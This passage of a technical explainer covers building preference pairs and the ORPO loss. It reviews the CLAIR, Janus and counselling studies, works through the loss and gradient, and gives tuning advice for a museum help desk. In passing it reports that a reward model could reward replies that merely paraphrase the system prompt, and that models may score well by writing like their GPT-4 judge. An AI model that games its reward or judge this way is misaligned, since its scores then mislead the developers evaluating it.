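The most informative comparison is between a revision and a new reply. Under APO-zero, a loss that the study introduces, training on the revised pairs raised the score by 7.65 points, while training on the new replies lowered it by 1.7. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen reply in both cases, so the quality of the author can't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to irrelevant differences between the new replies and the rejected ones, which the model learns along with the improvements.

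However, the advantage of revision depended on the loss. With DPO, the model gained less from revised pairs than from its own ranked replies, though on a later version of the test the two gains were about equal, at 5.05 and 5.20 points. DPO only requires the chosen reply's probability to rise relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall. APO-zero raises the chosen reply's probability and lowers the rejected one's. ORPO also has a term that directly raises the chosen reply's probability, so revised pairs may suit it better than they suit DPO, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test ORPO.

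Their figures are also somewhat inflated because they used the same benchmark to pick each best checkpoint. With APO-zero, the average gain from revised pairs across all 18 checkpoints was 2.93 points. The benchmark measures knowledge and reasoning, and they asked the reviser for clarity, correctness and engagement. A museum would have to tell its reviser to fix only the rule violation, or the chosen replies would become more engaging as well as more honest.

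In a revised pair, the model wrote the rejected reply itself, so it starts out giving that reply a high probability and usually gives a lower one to the revision, which is in another model's wording. DPO measures the change since the start of training, so this initial gap doesn't affect it, but ORPO compares the current probabilities and has to close the gap. In the CLAIR experiments, the change in probability favoured the chosen replies, but the rejected ones were still more probable after training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues leave open whether training should continue until the order reverses.

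### Rejecting a good reply to another prompt

A rejected reply doesn't have to be bad in general. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) paired a chosen reply written to follow the given system prompt with a rejected reply written to follow a different one. They wanted a model that could follow system prompts it had never seen, and named it Janus.

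The Multifaceted Collection is a dataset of about 197,000 system prompts with replies. Its 65,653 instructions were sampled and filtered from about 1.27 million in public preference datasets. The filtering removed, among others, instructions that already assigned the model a role. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system prompts describing what different users might want in style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, then wrote a reply to suit each prompt.

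In one example from their test set, the instruction asks which of two events caused the other, sunlight filling a room or someone opening the curtains. One system prompt calls for a straightforward logical analysis and another for a physics tutor's explanation. A good answer about how light behaves fits only the second prompt.

To make each preference pair, Lee and colleagues picked one of the three system prompts for an instruction. They used the reply to that prompt as the chosen response and a reply to one of the other two prompts as the rejected response. This gave about 66,000 pairs.

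Using the same two replies in two pairs, with the chosen and rejected roles swapped, should make it hard for a model to learn fluency instead of following the prompt. Suppose a developer has prompts A and B and a reply written for each. Under prompt A, the reply to A is chosen and the reply to B is rejected. Under prompt B, the roles are reversed. A scoring rule that ignores the prompt, such as "prefer the smoother reply", ranks the two replies the same way both times, so it gets exactly one pair right, and only a rule that takes the prompt into account can get both right.

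This benefit is inferred, since Lee and colleagues did not compare swapped replies with other kinds of rejected replies. They also used one pair per instruction, so the balance holds in their data only on average, and only if they picked the system prompt at random.

Swapped pairs leave another shortcut open. Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the pairs and found that it could reward replies that merely paraphrased the system prompt. Such a reply fits its own prompt better than a reply written for a different one. Further training on general helpfulness data prevented this. In the museum example, a model using this shortcut would tell visitors that it uses only the visitor sheet and keeps a plain tone, without telling them about the café.

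The chosen replies need checking too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test set's reference answers in much the same way as the chosen replies, and annotators found that 23.7% of those answers addressed the instruction but did not follow the system prompt. Another 6.3% were poor. If the training data has a similar share of failures, almost a quarter of its chosen replies ignore part of the system prompt.

Janus's replies differ in several ways, which suits a model that has to follow many prompts. A museum with a single prompt could change one rule at a time. It could replace "If the sheet lacks the answer, say so" with "If the sheet lacks the answer, give a typical time", have the same model answer under both versions, and use the reply to the altered prompt as the rejected response. Both replies should then be equally fluent and differ mainly in whether they follow the original rule. This method combines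 the advantages of swapping and revision, but neither study tested it.

### What the Janus models learned

Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B v0.2, a base model, with SFT, DPO and ORPO. They tested the resulting models on 921 combinations of an instruction and an unseen system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5 on four rubrics. The researchers ran the scoring three times and averaged the scores.

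The variants had different starting points and amounts of data, so the comparison isn't purely between losses:

| Training | Starting point | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 197,000 replies, four passes | 4.17 |
| SFT on a third of the data | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 66,000 replies | 4.14 |
| DPO | The model trained on a third of the data | 66,000 pairs, two passes | 4.24 |
| ORPO | Probably Mistral 7B v0.2 | Probably 66,000 pairs, one pass | 4.18 |

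KAIST AI's public model description, *Janus-DPO-7B*, documents the DPO row well. It lists the smaller SFT model as the base and gives 8,143 training steps of 16 pairs each, or two passes through about 65,000 pairs.

The paper's appendix doesn't name the checkpoint ORPO started from. KAIST AI's *Janus* (2024), the study's code repository, has a separate SFT step before DPO but none before ORPO, which suggests that ORPO began with the base model. According to the appendix, ORPO used the full collection. But the reward model used the same pairs as ORPO, and the repository lists 65,000 pairs in that set. If ORPO used those 65,000 pairs, the ORPO model trained on each chosen reply once, and in total on about a twelfth as many chosen replies as the SFT model, counting repeats.

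ORPO and full SFT differed by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. ORPO scored higher on two of the benchmark's five parts and lower on three. DPO scored 0.07 points higher than full SFT and 0.10 higher than its own starting point. Tripling the SFT data added 0.03 points.

The results tables give no uncertainty for these scores. If scores for individual replies had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the two sets of scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two averages would be roughly 0.055. The gap between ORPO and SFT would be well within that margin, and DPO's lead over SFT would be slightly outside it. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Lee and colleagues report only one model for each method. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish which loss is best for following a system prompt.

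The paper provides better evidence that the system prompts themselves matter. In a separate test, the researchers ran SFT on the tailored replies with and without the prompts that had produced them. The model scored 4.17 with the prompts and 4.01 without. A version trained on generally helpful replies under a standard prompt scored 3.87. The tailored replies therefore helped on their own, and including their prompts added a similar amount. This is a reason to keep the specification in the training input if the deployed model will also have it there. The test used no rejected replies, so it doesn't show what swapped pairs add.

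GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training replies and reference answers and also scored the results, so the Janus models may have gained partly by writing like the judge. Human comparisons ease this concern somewhat. Student evaluators rated the SFT version of Janus as better than or as good as Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 in 75.2% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% and GPT-4 in 66.4%. These figures include ties in which both replies were good. With 315 comparisons against each model, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for GPT-4, 57.9%, and names a different version of that model. The human evaluation did not include the ORPO or DPO versions of Janus.

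### Which mistake to reject

In Janus, the rejected response is one that suits another prompt. A developer can instead choose a rejected response that makes a particular kind of mistake. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested what difference the kind of mistake makes. They used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change habits such as drinking. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should respect the client's view while keeping the possibility of change open. A counsellor can fail by giving up on the goal (capitulation) or by arguing and lecturing (confrontation).

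The researchers scored replies on goal persistence, which capitulation lacks, and relational attunement, which confrontation lacks. They took 452 moments of client resistance from transcripts of demonstration sessions and used different topics for the training and test sets. For each moment they gathered candidate replies, including real therapists' words, good replies written by a model, deliberately bad replies and samples from the model being trained. All the sets of pairs drew their chosen replies from the same pool of good replies and differed only in the kind of failure used as the rejected reply.

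They trained with DPO and compared each trained model with its starting version on 142 test conversations. A win rate of 0.5 means no change. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Change to the model | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| SFT on the chosen replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO, rejecting both failures | 0.42 | 0.58 |
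| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Using confrontational replies as the rejected responses made the model more attuned to clients but less persistent. In one test conversation, a client said that he drank five or six beers over a whole evening rather than quickly. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking. The trained model told him he had a good point and dropped the concern. Across the test set, the share of replies containing directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%.

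Persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each of three models. Attunement rose less consistently, with no measurable gain for Qwen2.5-7B. Mixing the two failures in equal parts did not avoid the trade-off on Qwen3-8B, although Chen and colleagues ran that test only once.

Training on pairs whose rejected response capitulated had little effect, probably because the models rarely capitulated to begin with. When Chen and colleagues sampled replies from the untrained models, 3% to 9% capitulated and 24% to 60% were confrontational. They had 499 pairs with a capitulating rejected response for Qwen3-8B, enough to make the lack of change informative, but only 20 and 47 for the other two models, too few to rule out an effect.

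One of their example pairs shows why the trade-off is hard to avoid. The chosen reply asks the client what feels most important, while the rejected one tells him to set a date for quitting. Both got the top score for goal persistence. But the rejected reply pursues the goal through firm advice, and training against firm advice can weaken goal persistence even when the two replies score equally on it.

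Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to the training against confrontation. They note that adding one sentence to the prompt raised attunement more than the training did and lowered persistence less, by an amount that could be due to chance. But SFT on the chosen replies alone lowered persistence to 0.35, so the chosen replies can cause a loss without any rejected ones. ORPO includes SFT on the chosen reply, so it might have the same effect, although the study didn't test this.

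For the museum, the comparable risk is a model that sends every visitor to the phone. The fifth criterion, to give the answer if the sheet has it, guards against this only if some pairs test it. In those pairs, the chosen reply gives an answer from the sheet and the rejected reply says it isn't there. The museum's task should be easier than the counsellor's, because the sheet shows which behaviour is right for each question. The developer should first count the model's actual mistakes. If it never withholds an answer that is on the sheet, a few such pairs are probably enough.

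### Separate models for writing, labelling and testing

Chen and colleagues used different model families to write the synthetic replies, label the pairs and evaluate the trained models. AI judges tend to rate text from their own model family more highly, so if one model does all three jobs, its bias can enter the training data and then inflate the evaluation scores. They also gave the evaluation judge the replies in random order, without identifying which model had written each one.

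They repeated the confrontation experiment with a different judge labelling the pairs, and the win rates hardly changed, at 0.41 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias. Three people with training in counselling also compared 50 pairs of replies. Where there was a clear winner, their majority agreed with the judge 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. This agreement is stronger evidence for the overall direction of the result than for any single label.

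Chen and colleagues first had to improve the labelling judge. Two judges from different model families agreed only weakly on whether a reply kept the goal alive, with a kappa of 0.33. Kappa rose to 0.60 after the judge was required to quote the words that kept the goal alive before giving a passing score. The two figures come from different sets of replies, so the new requirement may not account for the whole improvement. The museum could likewise have its judge quote the line of the visitor sheet that supports each fact in a reply.

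### Selecting the pairs

Judges often name a winner between equally good replies, so developers often keep only pairs whose average scores differ by a clear margin. The right margin depends on how noisy the scores are. With the 20-point standard deviation assumed earlier and five scores per reply, a 10-point margin would still let through 43% of pairs whose replies are equally good. With 25 scores per reply, it would let through 8%.

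A margin on the total score can also discard useful near misses. With the museum's weights, the good café pair differs by 41.7 points. A pair whose only difference is an exclamation mark differs by 8.3 points, so a 10-point margin would remove it even though the verdict is certain. The checklist study avoided this by selecting the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item.

With that kind of filter, the chosen reply may be the worse one on the item in question. For example, if the honest reply D beats reply C, training on the pair would also teach the model D's excess length and exclamation marks, particularly with ORPO. The museum could require the chosen reply to do at least as well as the rejected one on every criterion. That rule would discard some pairs, but a reviser could repair others by shortening D and removing its exclamation marks.

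Length needs separate treatment because judges tend to favour longer replies, and a model can easily learn length. Chen and colleagues kept the lengths of the two replies in each pair within 15% of each other. Training changed the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies by about 5%. Llama-3.1-8B's replies became 13% shorter despite the matching, so a developer should still compare lengths before and after training. Minimal revision doesn't guarantee stable length either, since the best model in the CLAIR experiments wrote replies about 520 characters longer than before.

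If the two replies are the same length, the model can't learn a length preference from comparing them, but a loss that trains it to imitate the chosen reply will still teach it that reply's length. Janus wrote longer replies than GPT-4 Turbo, which Lee and colleagues attributed to SFT on long examples. The chosen replies should therefore be as long as the museum wants the model's answers to be. Pairs that teach the 60-word limit have to differ in length, so the museum should build them separately and keep them a small part of the set.

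The source of the rejected replies matters too. Scripted failures are easy to produce in any quantity, but the model may never make those mistakes. When Chen and colleagues used only scripted failures, the model learned to tell the chosen reply from the rejected one in about 80% of pairs, but its own replies did not measurably change until they added samples from the model itself. This supports using the model's own mistakes, but less firmly than Chen and colleagues suggest. The win rates they report for the scripted pairs are identical to those of a pilot run that used one pass through the data and half the later learning rate, and they attribute the pilot's failure to too small an update. The replies may have changed because of the longer training rather than the added samples.

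D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found larger gains when the judge ranked the model's own replies than when it ranked replies from other models. Their comparison has a different complication, because weaker models wrote about 80% of the winning replies in the set from other models. A plausible reason for both studies' results is that lowering the probability of a reply the model would almost never write changes little about what it does write.

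The model's mistakes change as it learns, so pairs built from its first version become less useful. After a round of training, the museum could sample the new model's replies to the same kinds of questions, have the judge score them, and build the next pairs from the rules the model still breaks. If the model no longer invents opening times but has begun to leave out the phone number, the next rejected replies should be ones that omit it.

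## How the ORPO loss works

Hong and colleagues added a penalty to the SFT loss, building on earlier work that penalised a model for giving high probability to words it had just used, in order to reduce repetition. That earlier method needed a list of unwanted tokens for each case, whereas ORPO takes its unwanted text from the rejected reply.

### From token probabilities to the loss

Let x be the input, which for the museum is the system prompt, the visitor sheet and the visitor's question, and let y be a reply of m tokens. The model gives each token a probability that depends on x and on the tokens before it. ORPO averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

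log P(y|x) = (1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

P is therefore the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A reply with an average log-probability of −0.8 has P = e^−0.8 = 0.449, so a typical token has a probability of about 45%. If the reply is 24 tokens long, the model's chance of generating exactly that reply is far smaller, about one in 220 million.

Averaging makes long and short replies comparable, since the probability of a whole reply shrinks with every added token. It also matters for the next step, which converts P to odds:

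odds(y|x) = P / (1 − P)

When P is tiny, 1 − P is almost 1, so the odds almost equal P. Without averaging, the odds ratio would therefore hardly differ from a ratio of probabilities. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k to mean that the model is k times more likely to generate the reply than not to. With an averaged P, this is loosely true of a typical token but not of the whole reply.

The odds ratio compares the two replies in a pair:

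OR = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)

Its logarithm is zero when the model finds the two replies equally probable per token, and positive when it favours the chosen one. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts that logarithm to a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm of the result is the penalty:

L_OR = −log σ(log OR) = log(1 + 1/OR)

With an odds ratio of 1, the penalty is 0.693. It falls to 0.105 at a ratio of 9 and rises to 2.303 at a ratio of 1/9. The penalty never reaches zero, so it always pushes the ratio up, but more weakly as the ratio grows.

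The complete loss for one pair is

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ L_OR

where L_SFT = −log P(chosen) and λ sets the weight of the penalty, often 0.1. The penalty also favours imitation a little, because it contains its own −log P(chosen), as the expansion of the loss in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) makes explicit.

### A worked pair

Suppose that before training, the museum's model gives the honest café reply an average log-probability of −0.8 and the reply with invented hours −0.7, so the wrong reply is slightly more likely per token. After some training, the averages are −0.5 and −1.2. The two middle rows of the table show what the loss would be if only one reply's average had changed. All rows use λ = 0.1.

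| | Chosen | Rejected | Odds ratio | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Only the rejected reply falls | −0.8 | −1.2 | 1.89 | 0.424 | 0.842 |
| Only the chosen reply rises | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.56 | 0.495 | 0.549 |
| Both move | −0.5 | −1.2 | 3.58 | 0.247 | 0.525 |

For the first row, P is 0.449 for the chosen reply and 0.497 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.816 and 0.986, and their ratio is 0.827. The penalty is log(1 + 1/0.827) = 0.793, and the total is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.793 = 0.879.

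When both replies move, the total falls by 0.355. The SFT term accounts for 0.3 of that, or about 85%. Making the invented reply much less probable, with no change to the honest one, lowers the total by only 0.037. Raising the honest reply's average from −0.8 to about −0.77 would lower it by the same amount.

At this weight, ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen reply. This fits the Janus results, in which ORPO and plain SFT scored almost the same. But the balance depends on λ. For the same change in the two replies' probabilities, the SFT term would account for 52% of the fall in loss at λ = 0.5 and 35% at λ = 1.

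### What the gradient does

The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. For the penalty it is

∇L_OR = −δ h

δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

h = ∇log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected))

Hong and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but their definition of the loss requires it. Without it, training would make the rejected reply more probable.

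The factor δ measures how wrong the model's ranking of the pair still is. It is close to 1 when the model gives the rejected reply much higher odds than the chosen one, 0.5 when the odds are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen reply has much higher odds. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore add little to the penalty's gradient.

The factor h gives the direction, toward the chosen reply and away from the rejected one, and scales each side by 1/(1 − P). This scaling is 1.1 at P = 0.1, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. The formula therefore implies that it amplifies the gradient when P is high, although Hong and colleagues write that it does so when P is low. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) showed in *RainbowPO* that when the model slightly favours the chosen reply, ORPO's penalty is close to a DPO loss with length averaging and no reference model. The strength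 of that loss is 1/(1 − P) for the rejected reply, so it also grows with P.

Adding the SFT term gives the total push on each reply. In the worked pair, δ is 0.547 before training, so the upward push on the chosen reply is 1 + 0.1 × 0.547 / 0.551 = 1.10, and the downward push on the rejected reply is 0.1 × 0.547 / 0.503 = 0.11. The upward push is about 10 times as strong as the downward push. After training, the pushes are 1.06 and 0.03, and the upward push is about 34 times as strong.

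The penalty can also be much larger. If the chosen reply has P = 0.5 and the rejected one P = 0.9, δ is 0.9 and the downward push is also 0.9, not far below the upward push of 1.18. An instruction-tuned model can give its own replies a P nearly that high. If the rejected replies are the model's own samples and the chosen ones are another model's revisions, the penalty may therefore be much stronger than λ = 0.1 suggests. It would be worth computing P for a few dozen pairs before the first run.

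The revised café pair from the previous section shows another effect of averaging. Its two replies have 24 words each and share the first 11 and the last six, so seven words differ. The penalty's pushes on the shared first sentence nearly cancel as long as P is similar for both replies, leaving mostly the SFT push there. If the model came to favour the honest version of the seven differing words by 1 unit of log-probability each (treating words as tokens, and the rest as unchanged), the averages would differ by only 7/24, or 0.29. The odds ratio for a closely matched pair therefore stays near 1 for longer, and small values on the training curves are normal for such data.

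### A wrongly chosen reply

The large upward push makes labelling errors harmful. If the judge prefers the reply with invented hours, the SFT term trains the model to reproduce that reply token by token, just as it would the honest one. With SFT alone, a model trained on café pairs with 10% of the labels wrong would tend to invent hours about 10% of the time, because the loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in its data.

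The penalty can correct for some of this, but not much at λ = 0.1. In the worked pair before training, a correct label pushes the invented reply down by 0.11, while a swapped label pushes it up by 1.09. If about 9% of the labels were wrong, these effects would cancel and the loss would no longer, on average, push directly against the invented reply. The model would still come to favour the honest reply, because it imitates that reply in the other 91% of pairs. As the penalty fades during training, fewer wrong labels are enough to cancel it. When the museum checks its labels by hand, it should therefore look first at whether each chosen reply is fit to copy, since a pair with two bad replies does more harm than a pair with two good ones.

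### Why odds and not probabilities

A simpler penalty would replace the odds ratio with the probability ratio, P(chosen)/P(rejected). Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected replies too harshly when the model is learning the task at the same time. They drew 50,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratios were more spread out than the log probability ratios. A given gap between two probabilities therefore produces a larger odds ratio than probability ratio, so the penalty shrinks before the gap becomes extreme.

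In the worked pair, the chosen reply has a log-probability of −0.5 and the rejected reply −1.2, which gives an odds ratio of 3.58. For the probability ratio to reach 3.58, the rejected reply would have to fall to −1.77.

However, the odds ratio is milder than a probability ratio only after training has separated the two replies. Before training, its downward push on the rejected reply, leaving out λ, is 1.09, compared with 0.52 for a probability ratio. When the log-probabilities reach −0.5 for the chosen reply and −1.2 for the rejected one, the two pushes are about equal, at 0.31 and 0.33. If the rejected reply then falls to −2, they are 0.11 and 0.18.

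Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs, using the same settings. The average log-probability of rejected replies quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio it did so only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports choosing the odds ratio at those settings, though a smaller weight on the probability ratio might have made its effect milder too. The uniform random numbers are only an illustration, since real replies have a much narrower range of P. For replies with low P, the two ratios are nearly the same.

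### Training without a reference model

DPO needs the log-probability of each reply under both the model in training and the frozen reference model. That takes four forward passes (runs of a text through a model) per pair of replies. ORPO needs two because it uses only the model in training. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, describes joining the two replies into a single batch, which is faster on some hardware but takes the same amount of arithmetic.

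ORPO saves less than half of the total compute, because training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, and both methods run it only on the model being trained. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, DPO uses the equivalent of eight forward passes per pair and ORPO six, a saving of 25%. DPO's reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which removes most of the difference when training goes through the data several times.

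ORPO saves memory because it doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. In a common setup, training all the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 128 GB for the weights, gradients and optimiser, while a frozen copy takes about 16 GB. Leaving out the copy saves about 11% of the total, before counting the memory for the text being processed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 50%, which would be right if both models took up equal space, but they usually don't. The smaller saving can still be enough to fit a model on the available hardware.

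According to the same guide, ORPO can do without a reference model because the SFT term anchors the model to reasonable text. This is partly true, but the SFT term keeps the model close to the chosen replies, whereas a reference model would keep it close to its earlier behaviour. The museum's chosen replies are all short answers about galleries, so nothing in the loss preserves the model's other abilities. A help desk may not need many of them, but it might need to answer in French, so the museum should check that the model still can.

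### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues ran their most controlled comparison on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used two sets of pairs: HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from human comparisons, and UltraFeedback, whose replies GPT-4 had scored. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same set then chose between the replies of two trained models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won.

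| Model | HH-RLHF, against SFT | HH-RLHF, against DPO | UltraFeedback, against SFT | UltraFeedback, against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 73.2 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 57.8 |

ORPO also won at least 65.7% of comparisons with reinforcement learning. It lost to DPO on the smallest model, roughly tied on the middle one and won on the largest. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with model size, but three small models are weak evidence for a trend.

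The methods also had different amounts of training. The SFT models made one pass through the data, and the DPO models then made up to three more. The ORPO models made up to ten, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Some of ORPO's lead over SFT may come from training on the chosen replies more times.

To test larger models, Hong and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 6.35% of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. The SFT and DPO versions of Llama-2 7B produced output that the researchers couldn't evaluate. They counted this in ORPO's favour, but the SFT model failed even before DPO, so the failure may be due more to how they trained the baseline than to any advantage of ORPO.

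Their best model, Mistral-ORPO-β, started from Mistral 7B and won 12.20% of its comparisons after one pass through UltraFeedback. Zephyr β, a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO, partly on the same data, won 10.99%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance. Both figures are low by later standards. Zhao and colleagues reported 47.92% on the same test for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with their own loss. In their one-pass comparison, ORPO scored below DPO.

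The Mistral models also did well on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, but most of this evidence depends on ratings by GPT-4 models. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback replies, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A model that learned to write the kind of replies GPT-4 rates highly would do well on these tests even if it had not become better at following instructions.

IFEval is more informative about specifications because a program checks the replies. Mistral-ORPO-β met 66.19% of the individual instructions under the lenient count, and met every instruction in 52.87% of prompts under the strict count. Hong and colleagues didn't report IFEval scores for an SFT or DPO version, so the figures don't show how much ORPO contributed.

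They do suggest that the quality of the pairs matters. The researchers used the same settings to train Mistral-ORPO-α on the original UltraFeedback and the β version on a cleaned set of similar size. The α version met 61.63% of instructions by the lenient count and every instruction in 50.09% of prompts by the strict one. The β version scored 4.6 and 2.8 points higher, though some of that difference could be random because each version was trained only once.

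ORPO also made replies to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. Hong and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 160 prompts and measured their similarity with a separate model, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Phi-2's replies scored 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO. Replies to different prompts were less alike after ORPO, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.60 after DPO, which they interpreted as a closer fit to each instruction. Llama-2 showed the same pattern, but its DPO version was the one whose output they couldn't evaluate.

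A museum probably wants consistent answers to the café question, but a model that gives nearly the same reply every time is harder to train further, because its eight samples may all be good or all bad. To build a second round of pairs, the museum may need more samples, a higher sampling temperature or more revisions.

### Choosing the settings

The main settings are λ, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the number of passes through the data (epochs). Published values vary widely:

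| Source | λ | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters | 0.1 to 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 for Mistral, up to 10 for the others |
| Hugging Face, defaults | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, example | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| ModelScope, example with LoRA | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

The last row comes from ModelScope's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, a tutorial that trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply in Chinese, using Chinese replies as chosen and English replies as rejected. The tutorial uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights and usually needs a higher learning rate. It shows a few sample replies but no measurements, so it is an example of a working configuration but not evidence that λ = 0.5 is better.

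Hong and colleagues tested λ more directly by training Mistral 7B at three values. At 0.1, the chosen replies became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable, and the two probabilities stayed close together. At 0.5, the probability of the chosen replies rose and that of the rejected ones fell. At 1.0, both probabilities fell and the gap between them widened. On MT-Bench, the model trained at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong. It did better on role play, humanities and science questions.

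At λ = 0.1, the museum's model may learn the honest reply without becoming much less likely to invent opening hours. At λ = 1.0, it may lose accuracy, which a help desk that quotes prices needs. The effect also varies between models, since OPT-350M at λ = 1.0 kept raising the probability of its chosen replies while that of the rejected ones fell. The museum could reasonably start at 0.1 and try 0.25 and 0.5 if the model still breaks rules that the pairs cover.

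The learning rate depends partly on the starting point. A base model still has to learn how to answer questions, so it may need a rate close to the one Hong and colleagues used. A model that already follows instructions has less to learn and could lose some of its existing abilities, so a rate closer to the Hugging Face default suits it better. With a few hundred pairs, many epochs would probably teach the museum's model to recite its chosen replies, so one to three epochs is safer.

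The trainer's length limits can also cut off part of the specification. By default, the Hugging Face trainer allows 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together. In the early 2025 version, if an example was too long, the trainer first shortened the prompt to its last 512 tokens. Because the system prompt comes at the beginning, a long specification would lose its opening rules, and the model would train on pairs without the text that explains them. The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* no longer lists the separate prompt limit but keeps the overall one. The museum's prompt might fit, but many commercial system prompts are several times longer. A developer should raise the limit above the longest example and read a few processed examples before training.

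The 2026 version also moves ORPO into the library's experimental section, so the developer should record which version was used to train each model. A trial takes little computing time. Hugging Face estimates about 30 minutes on eight GPUs to train a model with half a billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which has far more pairs than the museum would.

### Reading the training curves

The trainer records several quantities as it runs, and their names can mislead. Hugging Face calls λ "beta", and its "rewards" are average log-probabilities multiplied by λ, with no reward model involved. For the worked pair, the log would show these values:

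| Name in the log | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| nll_loss | SFT loss on the chosen reply | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| log_odds_chosen | Logarithm of the odds ratio | −0.19 | 1.27 |
| log_odds_ratio | Penalty with its sign reversed | −0.79 | −0.25 |
| rewards/chosen | λ × average log-probability, chosen | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| rewards/rejected | λ × average log-probability, rejected | −0.07 | −0.12 |
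| rewards/margins | Difference between the two rewards | −0.01 | 0.07 |

It also records rewards/accuracies, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply has the higher average log-probability. The rewards are multiplied by λ, so for the same change in the model, the margins in a run at λ = 0.5 are five times as large as those in a run at λ = 0.1. log_odds_chosen is better for comparing such runs because it does not include λ.

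A rising margin alone can't establish that the model is writing better replies, although Hugging Face advises reading it as a sign of improvement. The margin also rises when both replies become less probable and the rejected one's probability falls faster, as happened with Mistral at λ = 1.0. A model can also learn to rank most pairs correctly with no measurable change in its own replies, as Chen and colleagues found with scripted failures.

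The chosen and rejected curves are more useful when read together. If both rise and the log odds stay flat, the model is learning the museum's general style but not the difference between honest and invented answers. Possible causes are pairs that differ too little, many wrong labels, or a λ that is too low. If both fall, the penalty is probably too strong, and the developer should lower λ or the learning rate. If the chosen curve rises while the rejected one falls or stays level, training is working as intended.

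The developer should also plot all of these curves for pairs held out of training. If the SFT loss keeps falling on the training pairs but starts to rise on the held-out pairs, the model has begun to memorise, and the developer should go back to the checkpoint before the rise. In most of their DPO runs, Hong and colleagues got the best results from the first or second epoch, although they had planned three.

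The curves don't show what the model writes when a visitor asks a question. The trainer can generate replies during evaluation, but this option is off by default. The museum should turn it on, or sample replies itself at each checkpoint, and count how many still contain a made-up opening time.

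## When to use ORPO and when another method

If the model still invents opening times after ORPO, the museum may get better results by training on the same preference pairs with another loss, though each alternative has problems. The closest alternatives are DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization).

### What DPO and SimPO compare

DPO compares how much each reply's probability has changed since the start of training:

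L_DPO = −log σ(β [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the reply's total log-probability under the model minus its total under the reference model. β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off as the gap grows. Comparing the model with the reference ties it to its earlier behaviour, which ORPO doesn't do. But a rejected reply that starts out much more probable than the chosen one can still be more probable after training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that the chosen reply had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs after DPO.

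Their own loss compares the current averages, as ORPO does:

L_SimPO = −log σ(β [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)] − γ)

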